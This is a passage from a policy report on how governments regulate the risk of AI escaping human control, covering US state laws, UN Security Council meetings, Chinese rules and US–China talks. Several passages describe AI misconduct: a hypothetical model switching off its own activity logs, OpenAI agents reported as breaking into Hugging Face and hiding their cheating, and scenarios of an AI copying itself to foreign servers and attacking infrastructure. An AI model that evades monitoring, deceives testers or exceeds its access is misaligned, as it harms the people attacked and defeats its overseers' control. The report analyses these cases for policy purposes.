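Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law counts a model "escaping its developer's control" as a route to catastrophe, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditors will check whether companies keep to their own standards, according to *Show Your Work*. The audits do not begin until 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will operate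 their models there as well as in the rest of the country.

| | EU AI Act and code | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Companies offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
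| Main duties | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Shutdown ability, safety protocol, annual audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state |
| What must they report? | Serious incidents; the code allows 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
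| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force? | Since August 2025 | No | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

### A model that disables its own monitoring

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model above every threshold in the table and plans to sell it in America and Europe. During a routine test of its programming skills, the model switches off the software that records its actions, then finishes the task. An engineer notices the next morning. Nobody is hurt, and the model never leaves the company's computers.

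In California, the company would have to report this within 15 days only if the model had used "deceptive techniques" to defeat its monitoring, in a way that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Filling the log with false entries would clearly be deceptive, but openly switching it off might count as disobedience instead. The company would also have to conclude that a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage had become materially more likely. It makes that judgment itself and could honestly decide that one missing log does not meet the standard.

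The duty to report could also depend on why the engineers ran the test. California exempts deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exemption would not apply to a programming test, but if the engineers had set out to see whether the model would sabotage its monitoring, the company would not have to file an incident report, however alarming the result. There is some reason for the exemption, since companies might run fewer such tests if they had to report every bad result to the state. The finding should still appear in the company's risk assessments, which it must summarise when it releases the model.

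From January, New York will apply the same definition but allow only 72 hours.

The company would probably not have to file an incident report in the EU, because the AI Act defines serious incidents by the harm they cause, such as a death or a disrupted power supply. But if it had signed the code, it would have to consider the episode when assessing the risk of loss of control, and it could not sell the model in Europe until it judged that risk acceptable.

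SB 1047 would have required the most. A company would have had to report an incident to the attorney general within 72 hours, and could not have released a model while an unreasonable risk remained. The bill counted a "critical failure" of technical controls as an incident if the failure demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and it made no exception for tests.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report its agents' behaviour. Their test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so California's exemption might not cover the way they hid their cheating. It is also debatable whether they materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027. The public may therefore never learn from the state whether OpenAI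 thought it had to report.

### Washington's campaign against state laws

In 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the federal budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from October 2026, attributes the defeat to objections about child safety and states' rights from both parties and from Republican governors. The vote is therefore poor evidence that senators were worried about loss of control. But removing the ban left California free to enact SB 53 three months later.

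President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states whose AI laws conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and to set conditions that could cost those states some federal broadband money. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016.

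An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to do it. Its first attempt in court came in April 2026, when the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, not loss of control. The department argued that the law would effectively force companies to consider people's race and sex. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May, though it had already delayed the original after heavy criticism from industry. The department would need a different argument to challenge a law that requires companies to report deceptive models.

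ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Illinois enacted its law three weeks later, and by late October Massachusetts legislators were negotiating a bill that could require independent evaluations of AI models.

Congress had still not overridden the state laws by early December 2026. A bipartisan House draft, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state rules to survive the midterm elections, but think a federal standard is possible once Democrats control both chambers in January. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state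 can let companies meet the law's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict.

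## What has the United Nations done with the warning?

The UN Security Council has 15 members and can give orders that every country must follow. Between July 2023 and September 2026 it held four high-level meetings on AI but gave no orders. The General Assembly includes all 193 member countries but can usually only make recommendations. It passed two general resolutions on AI, then created a panel of scientists to study it.

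| | July 2023 | December 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convened by | Britain | United States | South Korea | France |
| Invited experts and executives | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Yejin Choi (Stanford) | Bengio, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) |
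| A member's remark about AI escaping control | China: AI should not become a "runaway horse" | South Korea: danger could come from AI "out of human control" | South Korea: AI might "escape human control" | France: compared AI to HAL 9000, a film computer that turns on its crew |
| Agreed text | None | None | None | None |

### The meetings of 2023 to 2025

James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, chaired the first meeting on 18 July 2023. Clark told the Council that AI threatened peace because people could misuse it and because it was unpredictable. In the UN's summary, his example of unpredictability is people finding new uses for a system after its release, which is different from a system disobeying them. He urged governments not to leave AI to "a small number of firms competing with one another", as quoted in the Philippine News Agency's *UN holds first-ever talks on artificial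 intelligence*. Zeng went further, saying that the world needed both near-term and long-term strategies to prevent superintelligence from causing human extinction, according to *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* (Glenn, 2023).

The members raised more familiar concerns. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* quotes China's "runaway horse" remark, which could describe either a badly regulated industry or a machine that resists its operators. The United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people. Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council's AI meeting, key takeaways* reports that Russia questioned whether AI was a matter for the Council and suggested that experts discuss it for several years first.

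At the second meeting, on 19 December 2024, the invited experts included LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 statement on extinction. He told the Council there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk", according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). He argued that existing systems could not really reason or plan. He expected AI to surpass human intelligence one day but to "remain under our control", because guardrails would shape its behaviour much as inviolable laws would shape people's.

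LeCun's point about planning is less convincing now, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 19 months after he made it. His point about guardrails assumes that people can build ones that a system smarter than them cannot bypass, which other researchers doubt.

All 15 members spoke that day, but only South Korea clearly distinguished people abusing AI from AI escaping human control. Russia's ambassador agreed that AI must not "dominate human beings and human values", but again said that the Council was the wrong place to discuss it. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, who chaired the meeting, cited hackers, repressive governments and malfunctioning weapons. Slovenia repeated Secretary-General António Guterres's description of AI as an existential threat, then listed cyberattacks, disinformation, terrorist propaganda and autonomous weapons. Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit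 a year earlier, but its representative did not mention loss of control. He urged members to approach AI "decisively and optimistically".

The Council heard a much fuller version of the warning on 24 September 2025. Bengio named three risks: concentration of power, malicious use, and misalignment, which at its extreme could mean losing control. He said AI might come to "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control", according to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He asked governments to plan for this even if the probability was small. He also asked them to fund ways to verify agreements on AI, because countries that distrust each other will not rely on promises.

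Lee Jae Myung, South Korea's president, chaired the meeting and spoke of what would follow if AI were "to escape human control". But the consequences he listed were disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, which are mostly things people do with AI. In 2023, Senator Blumenthal had likewise taken Altman's warning about extinction to be about jobs. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said superintelligence was "on the horizon", but he described it as acting on people's behalf and worried mainly about weapons, disinformation and miscalculation.

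The most direct response to the warning was hostile. According to the UN's account, the American representative said that "so-called 'existential risks'" were among the ideological fixations that endanger progress, along with social equity and "climate catastrophism". He also rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

### The meeting of September 2026

France chaired the Council in September 2026 and scheduled its meeting for the 23rd, when many leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Incidents that summer had made the subject much more concrete. Hugging Face's investigators had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, and the heads of both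 companies briefed the Council.

Bengio told the ambassadors that the agents' actions "would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people thought the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also called for licensing of frontier AI. The companies have said they would slow down if competition didn't prevent it, but Bengio argued that they can slow down.

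Bengio is right that companies choose to race. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind, so slowing down is much easier if its rivals have to do it too. This is a reason for rules that cover all of them. Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote technical solutions that make AI safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

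Altman's warning that humanity could lose control of the future was far clearer than anything he had told the Senate in May 2023. He said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. If OpenAI followed this rule, it might have to hold off on building substantially more capable models, because the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute could find no such evidence for them. Altman did not say who should judge the evidence. He asked governments for common standards for measuring AI's abilities and risks, a fast system for reporting incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about new threats.

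Amodei said that AI, managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", as ABC News reported. In his opening remarks to the Senate in 2023 he had concentrated on biological weapons. Now he presented loss of control alongside misuse as one of two main risks, and said it could happen if AI's capabilities grew faster than developers' ability to control them. He proposed three kinds of cooperation:

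- Narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
- Ways for governments to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments.
- Common tests for loss of control and misuse, with a duty to notify others of incidents that matter for global security.

The ban on AI-designed bioweapons would be the easiest of these to agree on, because most countries have already renounced biological weapons. It would do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control. The tests would help most against such an escape, but they require companies to reveal what their best models can do, possibly to rival governments.

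Delangue, whose company had been the victim, was the least alarmed of the four. He warned against using science-fiction imagery and describing AI as if it were human, and said fear should not drive decisions. He was more worried that a few companies and countries would control powerful AI. He suggested requiring companies to share full "agent traces", the step-by-step records of what their agents did. This would be useful whether or not the wider warning is right, because outsiders had to search the internet to discover some of what OpenAI's agents had done.

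Delangue also wanted more open-source AI, which his company hosts. Open models let many more people study and defend against AI's dangers. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a flaw that leads it to resist control would be much harder to fix.

Governments disagreed more about who should deal with the danger than about the danger itself. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000. He wanted countries to write common rules within the UN. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, supported the company heads and promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20.

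Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that concern about controlling AI was "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. He told allies and partners that America wanted to share the technology's benefits with them. He did not deny the danger in these remarks, whereas the American representative a year earlier had dismissed existential risks as an ideological fixation. His position would be easier to defend if the United States had binding national rules to offer instead. Six days after the remarks, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the companies.

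Fu Cong, China's ambassador, also directed his remarks at Washington without naming it. According to ABC News, he warned countries not to form a "petty us-vs.-them clique" over technology or make others choose a camp. He accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", said countries should be free to choose their AI, and asked them to promote open-source models. He made much the same argument in December 2024, telling the Council that AI was not a cake for a small group to divide and that the UN should be the main channel for governing it.

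Fu has a reasonable point about legitimacy, since countries are unlikely to obey rules that a few rivals wrote without them. But his argument is mostly about access to technology. Even if every country could choose its models freely, somebody would still need to make sure those models stayed under human control. China's preference for UN rules is at least compatible with countries doing this together, unlike Kratsios's position.

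Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing AI's risks depends first on human control, but that each country should decide on its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for Xinhua's Chinese service (尚 and 谭, 2026). This approach works for AI used inside one country but is a poor fit for a system that can copy itself to a server in another.

Elsewhere at the UN that week, leaders were still talking about a different control problem, machines making decisions in war, which was easy to confuse with the Council's new subject. Guterres had warned of "killer robots" the day before, and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, told the General Assembly that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield.

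### What the Council could legally do

The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, it must first decide that something threatens international peace. It can then order countries to impose economic sanctions or cut communications and, as a last resort, authorise military force.

Suppose an AI system has copied itself onto rented computers in a dozen countries and is attacking power grids, and two of those countries refuse to shut the computers down. The Security Council could declare this a threat to peace and order the two countries to shut them down. It could also require every other country to block traffic from the computers involved.

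The Council could also act before an emergency. In 2004 it ordered all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. In principle it could order countries to make companies test frontier models and report dangerous incidents.

Lawyers would first have to work out how AI fits into Article 39. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, argues that the Council has barely considered the question. The Council's founders designed it to respond to identifiable culprits, usually governments, and it has no regular source of technical advice on AI. On 2 September 2026, three weeks before the French meeting, the Council held an informal discussion about AI's practical uses in preventing and resolving conflicts. Members find that subject less contentious than limits on what the most powerful countries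 may build.

The veto is a much bigger obstacle than the law. A Security Council decision on sanctions or new duties needs at least nine of 15 votes, and fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) votes against it. The United States could block a requirement to test frontier models even if the other 14 members voted for it. Most of the leading AI companies are American and their closest rivals are Chinese, so the two countries whose cooperation matters most can each block any order that applies to them.

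Kratsios's statement suggests that Washington would veto binding global rules, and Russia's suggests that Moscow might too. A government that expects a veto has little reason to draft a resolution. This probably helps explain why four meetings ended without even a modest text on loss of control.

The veto might matter less in an emergency. If an AI system were attacking American hospitals from servers abroad, the United States would want the Council's help. But preventing an escape requires earlier action, and a veto is most likely at that stage, while the danger is still uncertain and the cost of acting falls on particular companies.

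*Aware but Unwired* argues that the debates still have some value, because governments gradually help to create customary international law by repeating phrases such as "meaningful human control". Such law also depends on what countries do out of a sense of legal duty, and few governments have yet restricted a frontier model because they felt international law required it. The speeches may make it embarrassing for a government to oppose human control openly, but it can still interpret the phrase as it likes.

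### The General Assembly's panel and Dialogue

No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on AI are not binding. It passed two general resolutions on AI in 2024, both by consensus. In March, the United States introduced Resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that respects human rights and helps economies develop. China introduced Resolution 78/311, adopted that summer, on helping poorer countries build up their AI expertise and computing. Neither dealt mainly with AI escaping human control. The Assembly also addressed military AI in a separate resolution proposed by South Korea and the Netherlands.

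Some governments still distrusted each other despite the consensus. Russia's ambassador complained to the Council in December 2024 that the United States had just blacklisted four Russian technology companies, despite promising a fair and open business environment in its resolution.

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, which Guterres called the first universally endorsed framework on AI governance. They promised to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting intended to give every country a say. The General Assembly established both in August 2025.

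The panel has done more about the warning so far. In its account of the OpenAI incident, it told governments that the conditions for losing control had now come together outside a laboratory. Diplomats would have struggled to agree on a statement that blunt. The panel's scientists did not need their approval, which is an advantage over the summit declarations that every signatory had to accept. But the panel cannot force a company to hand over its models or records, or tell a government what to do with the panel's findings.

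A sceptical official might also notice how often Bengio delivers the warning. He signed both of the main public statements in 2023, testified to the Senate, chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and has now briefed the Council twice. He also founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on the safe-by-design AI he asked governments to promote. None of this makes him wrong, and the panel has 39 other members, but governments should not count each of his appearances as independent confirmation.

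The Dialogue has achieved less on frontier AI. It can help countries without their own AI companies take part in the discussion, but it has not produced common rules, and in November Guterres was still asking countries to agree on some.

### The Finnish–Norwegian call

Two days before the French meeting, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal cites recent cases of AI systems getting round safeguards in tests and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. It says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

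The signatories called on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators given enough access to do their work. They urged governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that all regions have access to expertise. They also called on UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

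The last demand is the most ambitious. It would give governments a reason to meet when a model became dangerous, rather than at the next scheduled summit. But someone would first have to define the thresholds, which ministers promised to do in Seoul in 2024 but had failed to do. Testing before deployment could also come too late to prevent an escape like the one by OpenAI's agents.

The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, a much wider group than the usual Western allies. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. No permanent member of the Security Council was among them, although Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia held elected seats, which come with a vote but no veto.

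Most of these governments gave up little by signing, because few of them have a leading AI company that would have to slow down. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of how much they would sacrifice to reduce the risk. But some of them kept working on the problem. Seven weeks later, Finland, Norway, Canada, the Netherlands and Bahrain were among the first six countries to sign the Paris Call, which took up the idea of sharing information about incidents.

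### Guterres's deadline

Guterres has asked for stronger institutions since the first Council meeting in July 2023, when he welcomed calls for a new UN body to govern AI. Governments eventually created the panel and the Dialogue, but neither has the power to govern AI. For much of that time, his most specific demand was for a binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. In 2025 he gave the Council four priorities for AI. The first was human control over the use of force, and none was about systems escaping their developers.

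On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can bring a threat to peace to the Security Council without any government's permission, but he cannot make its members agree on what to do.

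Guterres's deadline falls in the same month as the G20 summit where Britain wants leaders to adopt common safety standards. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to hold governments to the deadline.

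## What have Chinese officials said, and what have they agreed with Washington?

Chinese officials want the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, but in 2026 they also negotiated directly with the United States. President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the last two meetings, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Chinese officials had used that phrase for at least five years, but they do not always mean the same thing by "control".

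### Whose control?

China's cabinet, the State Council, called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in its 2017 national AI plan. In September 2021, an expert committee under the science ministry published ethical norms for AI, writing that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI should always remain under human control. China repeated the call for human control to foreign audiences in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

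In those two later texts, "control" means roughly what AI safety researchers mean by it. But at a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi used the word in two senses. He called for monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". He also wanted "independent and controllable" hardware and software, meaning that China should not depend on foreign suppliers such as Nvidia. Home-grown chips would protect China from American export controls but not from a misaligned model, which could run on those chips too.

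Officials also want the Communist Party to control AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites people to subvert the state. Following this rule is different from keeping AI under human control. A chatbot could follow it by refusing to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and still hide its abilities from its developers, while a model that always obeyed its user would break it by writing a history of the protests if the user asked for one.

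The two aims overlap, because a Party that tolerates no rival centre of power has good reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. Companies also use some of the same training methods to make models avoid forbidden subjects and refuse dangerous requests. But nobody can reliably check what goals a model has learned in the way a censor can check a chatbot's answers by reading them.

### The safety governance framework

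China's most direct official description of loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 by TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity. The committee warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the English titles of such documents can make them sound closer to Western AI safety research than they are.

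The committee's warning that AI could try to take power went further than the statement ministers had signed in Seoul four months earlier, which did not mention such an attempt. The committee classed the danger as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order. Its main remedy was emergency controls for AI used in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure.

The committee's second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and recommended that people keep ultimate control over AI systems. Both versions are guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

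### What the binding rules leave out

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. The State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan. Legislators instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, provides for research support and stronger risk monitoring but does not require models to pass a test.

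China's more detailed rules mostly govern what chatbots tell the public. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it launches a service that could sway public opinion. TC260's 2024 requirements for these assessments list 31 risks, mainly banned political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable.

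That pass mark may be reasonable for offensive remarks, but a model that tried to disable its monitoring in one test out of ten would be alarming. The committee advised companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but did not tell them how to test for these behaviors.

The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. The companies' promises to the White House that year had a similar gap. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents, usually within four hours. A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would probably have to report a break-in, but a laboratory might not have to report that its model had deceived its testers.

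### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. Each side was complaining about the other's conduct, which left little common ground on AI that might escape human control. The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

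Washington and Beijing made more progress on nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022, but China had not.

The promise is clear but narrow. By keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, it would limit the damage an escaped AI system could do, but it does not restrict how companies train or test their models. Neither country can check whether the other is keeping the promise. Keeping it also requires little sacrifice, because generals have their own reasons to want the final say over a nuclear launch.

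### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They signed nothing on AI that month, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Former American officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington useful information about China's progress and weaknesses. An official could want the talks for that reason without believing that AI might escape control.

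Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to prepare for Xi's visit. Bessent then said he hoped the two countries would develop protocols for the main risks of AI, including agents that get out of control, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Less than a week earlier, Trump had called AI's risks a hoax. Bessent blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's managers rather than its agents, and said that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked.

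Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control".

According to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), a Chinese-language account by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi also asked the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and to play to their strengths rather than guard against each other. The last point was probably a criticism of American chip controls. In the same account, Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

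The governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The dialogue covers AI in general, not only superintelligence.

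*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But the governments had not explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. Nearly two months later, they still had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

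Suppose an American company's AI agent copies itself to rented servers in Shanghai and starts breaking into Chinese banks. Beijing might reasonably suspect an American attack. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation and help Chinese engineers find the copies. But the American government would first have to know about the escape, and OpenAI's monitoring missed some of what its agents did that summer. China would then have to believe the message, even though a government that had launched a cyberattack might send the same one.

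Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubted the two countries would go much further soon. She told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete with each other.

### Has the dialogue met?

China's commerce ministry said that Chinese and US officials held their first AI dialogue during September's trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The governments planned another for November.

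In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Unlike the incident channel, which is useful only after something has gone wrong, shared testing methods could help prevent an escape.

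Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

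The next day, Bessent described a firmer agreement between the two presidents that no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would cover much more than the nuclear promise made in Lima. But the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions.

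It is unclear whether officials also held the separate session planned for November. Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting does not mention one. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Abiri thought the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

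### Does Beijing mean it?

The best evidence that Chinese officials are sincere is that the 2021 norms directed Chinese researchers and companies to keep AI under human control before the subject had much diplomatic value. Western company heads signed the statement on extinction two years later. Diplomatic motives do not easily explain the norms, or the detail in TC260's framework, which the committee wrote mainly for people who build and use AI in China.

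But talking about human control also serves China's interests abroad. It lets Xi appear more responsible than Trump while giving up little, and Chinese officials often pair it with objections to American technology restrictions. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI globally, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has many more allies at the UN than among the countries that build frontier AI.

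In mid-September 2026 China's foreign ministry also rejected appeals from American AI companies to slow development and warned against "spreading panic", according to *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha. Trump fears that a pause would let China catch up, and Chinese officials may suspect that it would keep China in second place. An official could hold either view and still think that loss of control is possible.

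China's economic policy points towards giving AI more freedom to act. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for AI agents and new smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The accompanying passage on safety mentions opaque models, invented facts and discrimination, but not systems that resist control. Chinese diplomats also promote open-source models, which nobody can recall after release.

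Chinese officials are probably sincere about the danger but do not yet consider it urgent. One reason may be that the most capable models are American, so they expect any escape to happen in the United States first. They have been willing to hold back Chinese companies over other concerns. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but had to wait for regulators' approval before opening it to the public at the end of August. The same regulators could make companies prove that a model does not resist being shut down, and they would not need an agreement with Washington to do it.

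## What do legislators and officials believe, and how can anyone tell?

Chinese officials rarely answer independent opinion polls, so outsiders have to infer what these officials believe from what they publish and do. British and American office-holders are easier to survey, but pollsters have mostly asked them how they use AI and who should regulate it, rather than whether it could escape human control.

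### Surveys of office-holders

YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs online between 3 and 31 May 2023. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. The survey's topics included jobs, fairness, the pace of change, and problems such as disinformation. Polling ended the day after AI company heads published their statement on extinction risk, so hardly any MPs could have had it in mind when they answered.

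Optimism is also a poor measure of disbelief. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both optimistic about AI's benefits, and both signed the statement.

In December 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT appeared, researchers emailed a questionnaire to 7,355 American state legislators, and 129 offices completed it. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports that 96% of respondents wanted careful management of AI and 65% thought it better to start regulating than to wait. 73% chose a statement calling AI's social and ethical risks "a major concern" over one saying that those risks would not be too difficult to address. Republicans were almost as likely as Democrats to choose it. The parties disagreed much more about formal government regulation, which 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favoured.

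The full questionnaire has no question about AI escaping human control. The closest one is about lethal autonomous weapons, which is a different debate. "Social and ethical risks" could cover anything from biased hiring to extinction, but the researchers' introduction mentioned facial recognition, social media and self-driving vehicles, so legislators probably had those in mind.

Other polls are even less relevant. *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (Axios, 2026) describes an anonymous poll of the Ohio legislature. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a much larger Penta Group survey of federal policymakers and senior staff, but the main finding is about how they use AI. *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* (HillFaith) covers a question about which level of government should regulate AI. *What influences attitudes about artificial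 intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) reports a survey of local officials about using AI in areas such as policing and transport.

| Who answered | Number of answers | Main subject | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British MPs, May 2023 | 108 of 650 MPs; response rate not given | Attitudes to AI | 23% felt they understood its implications |
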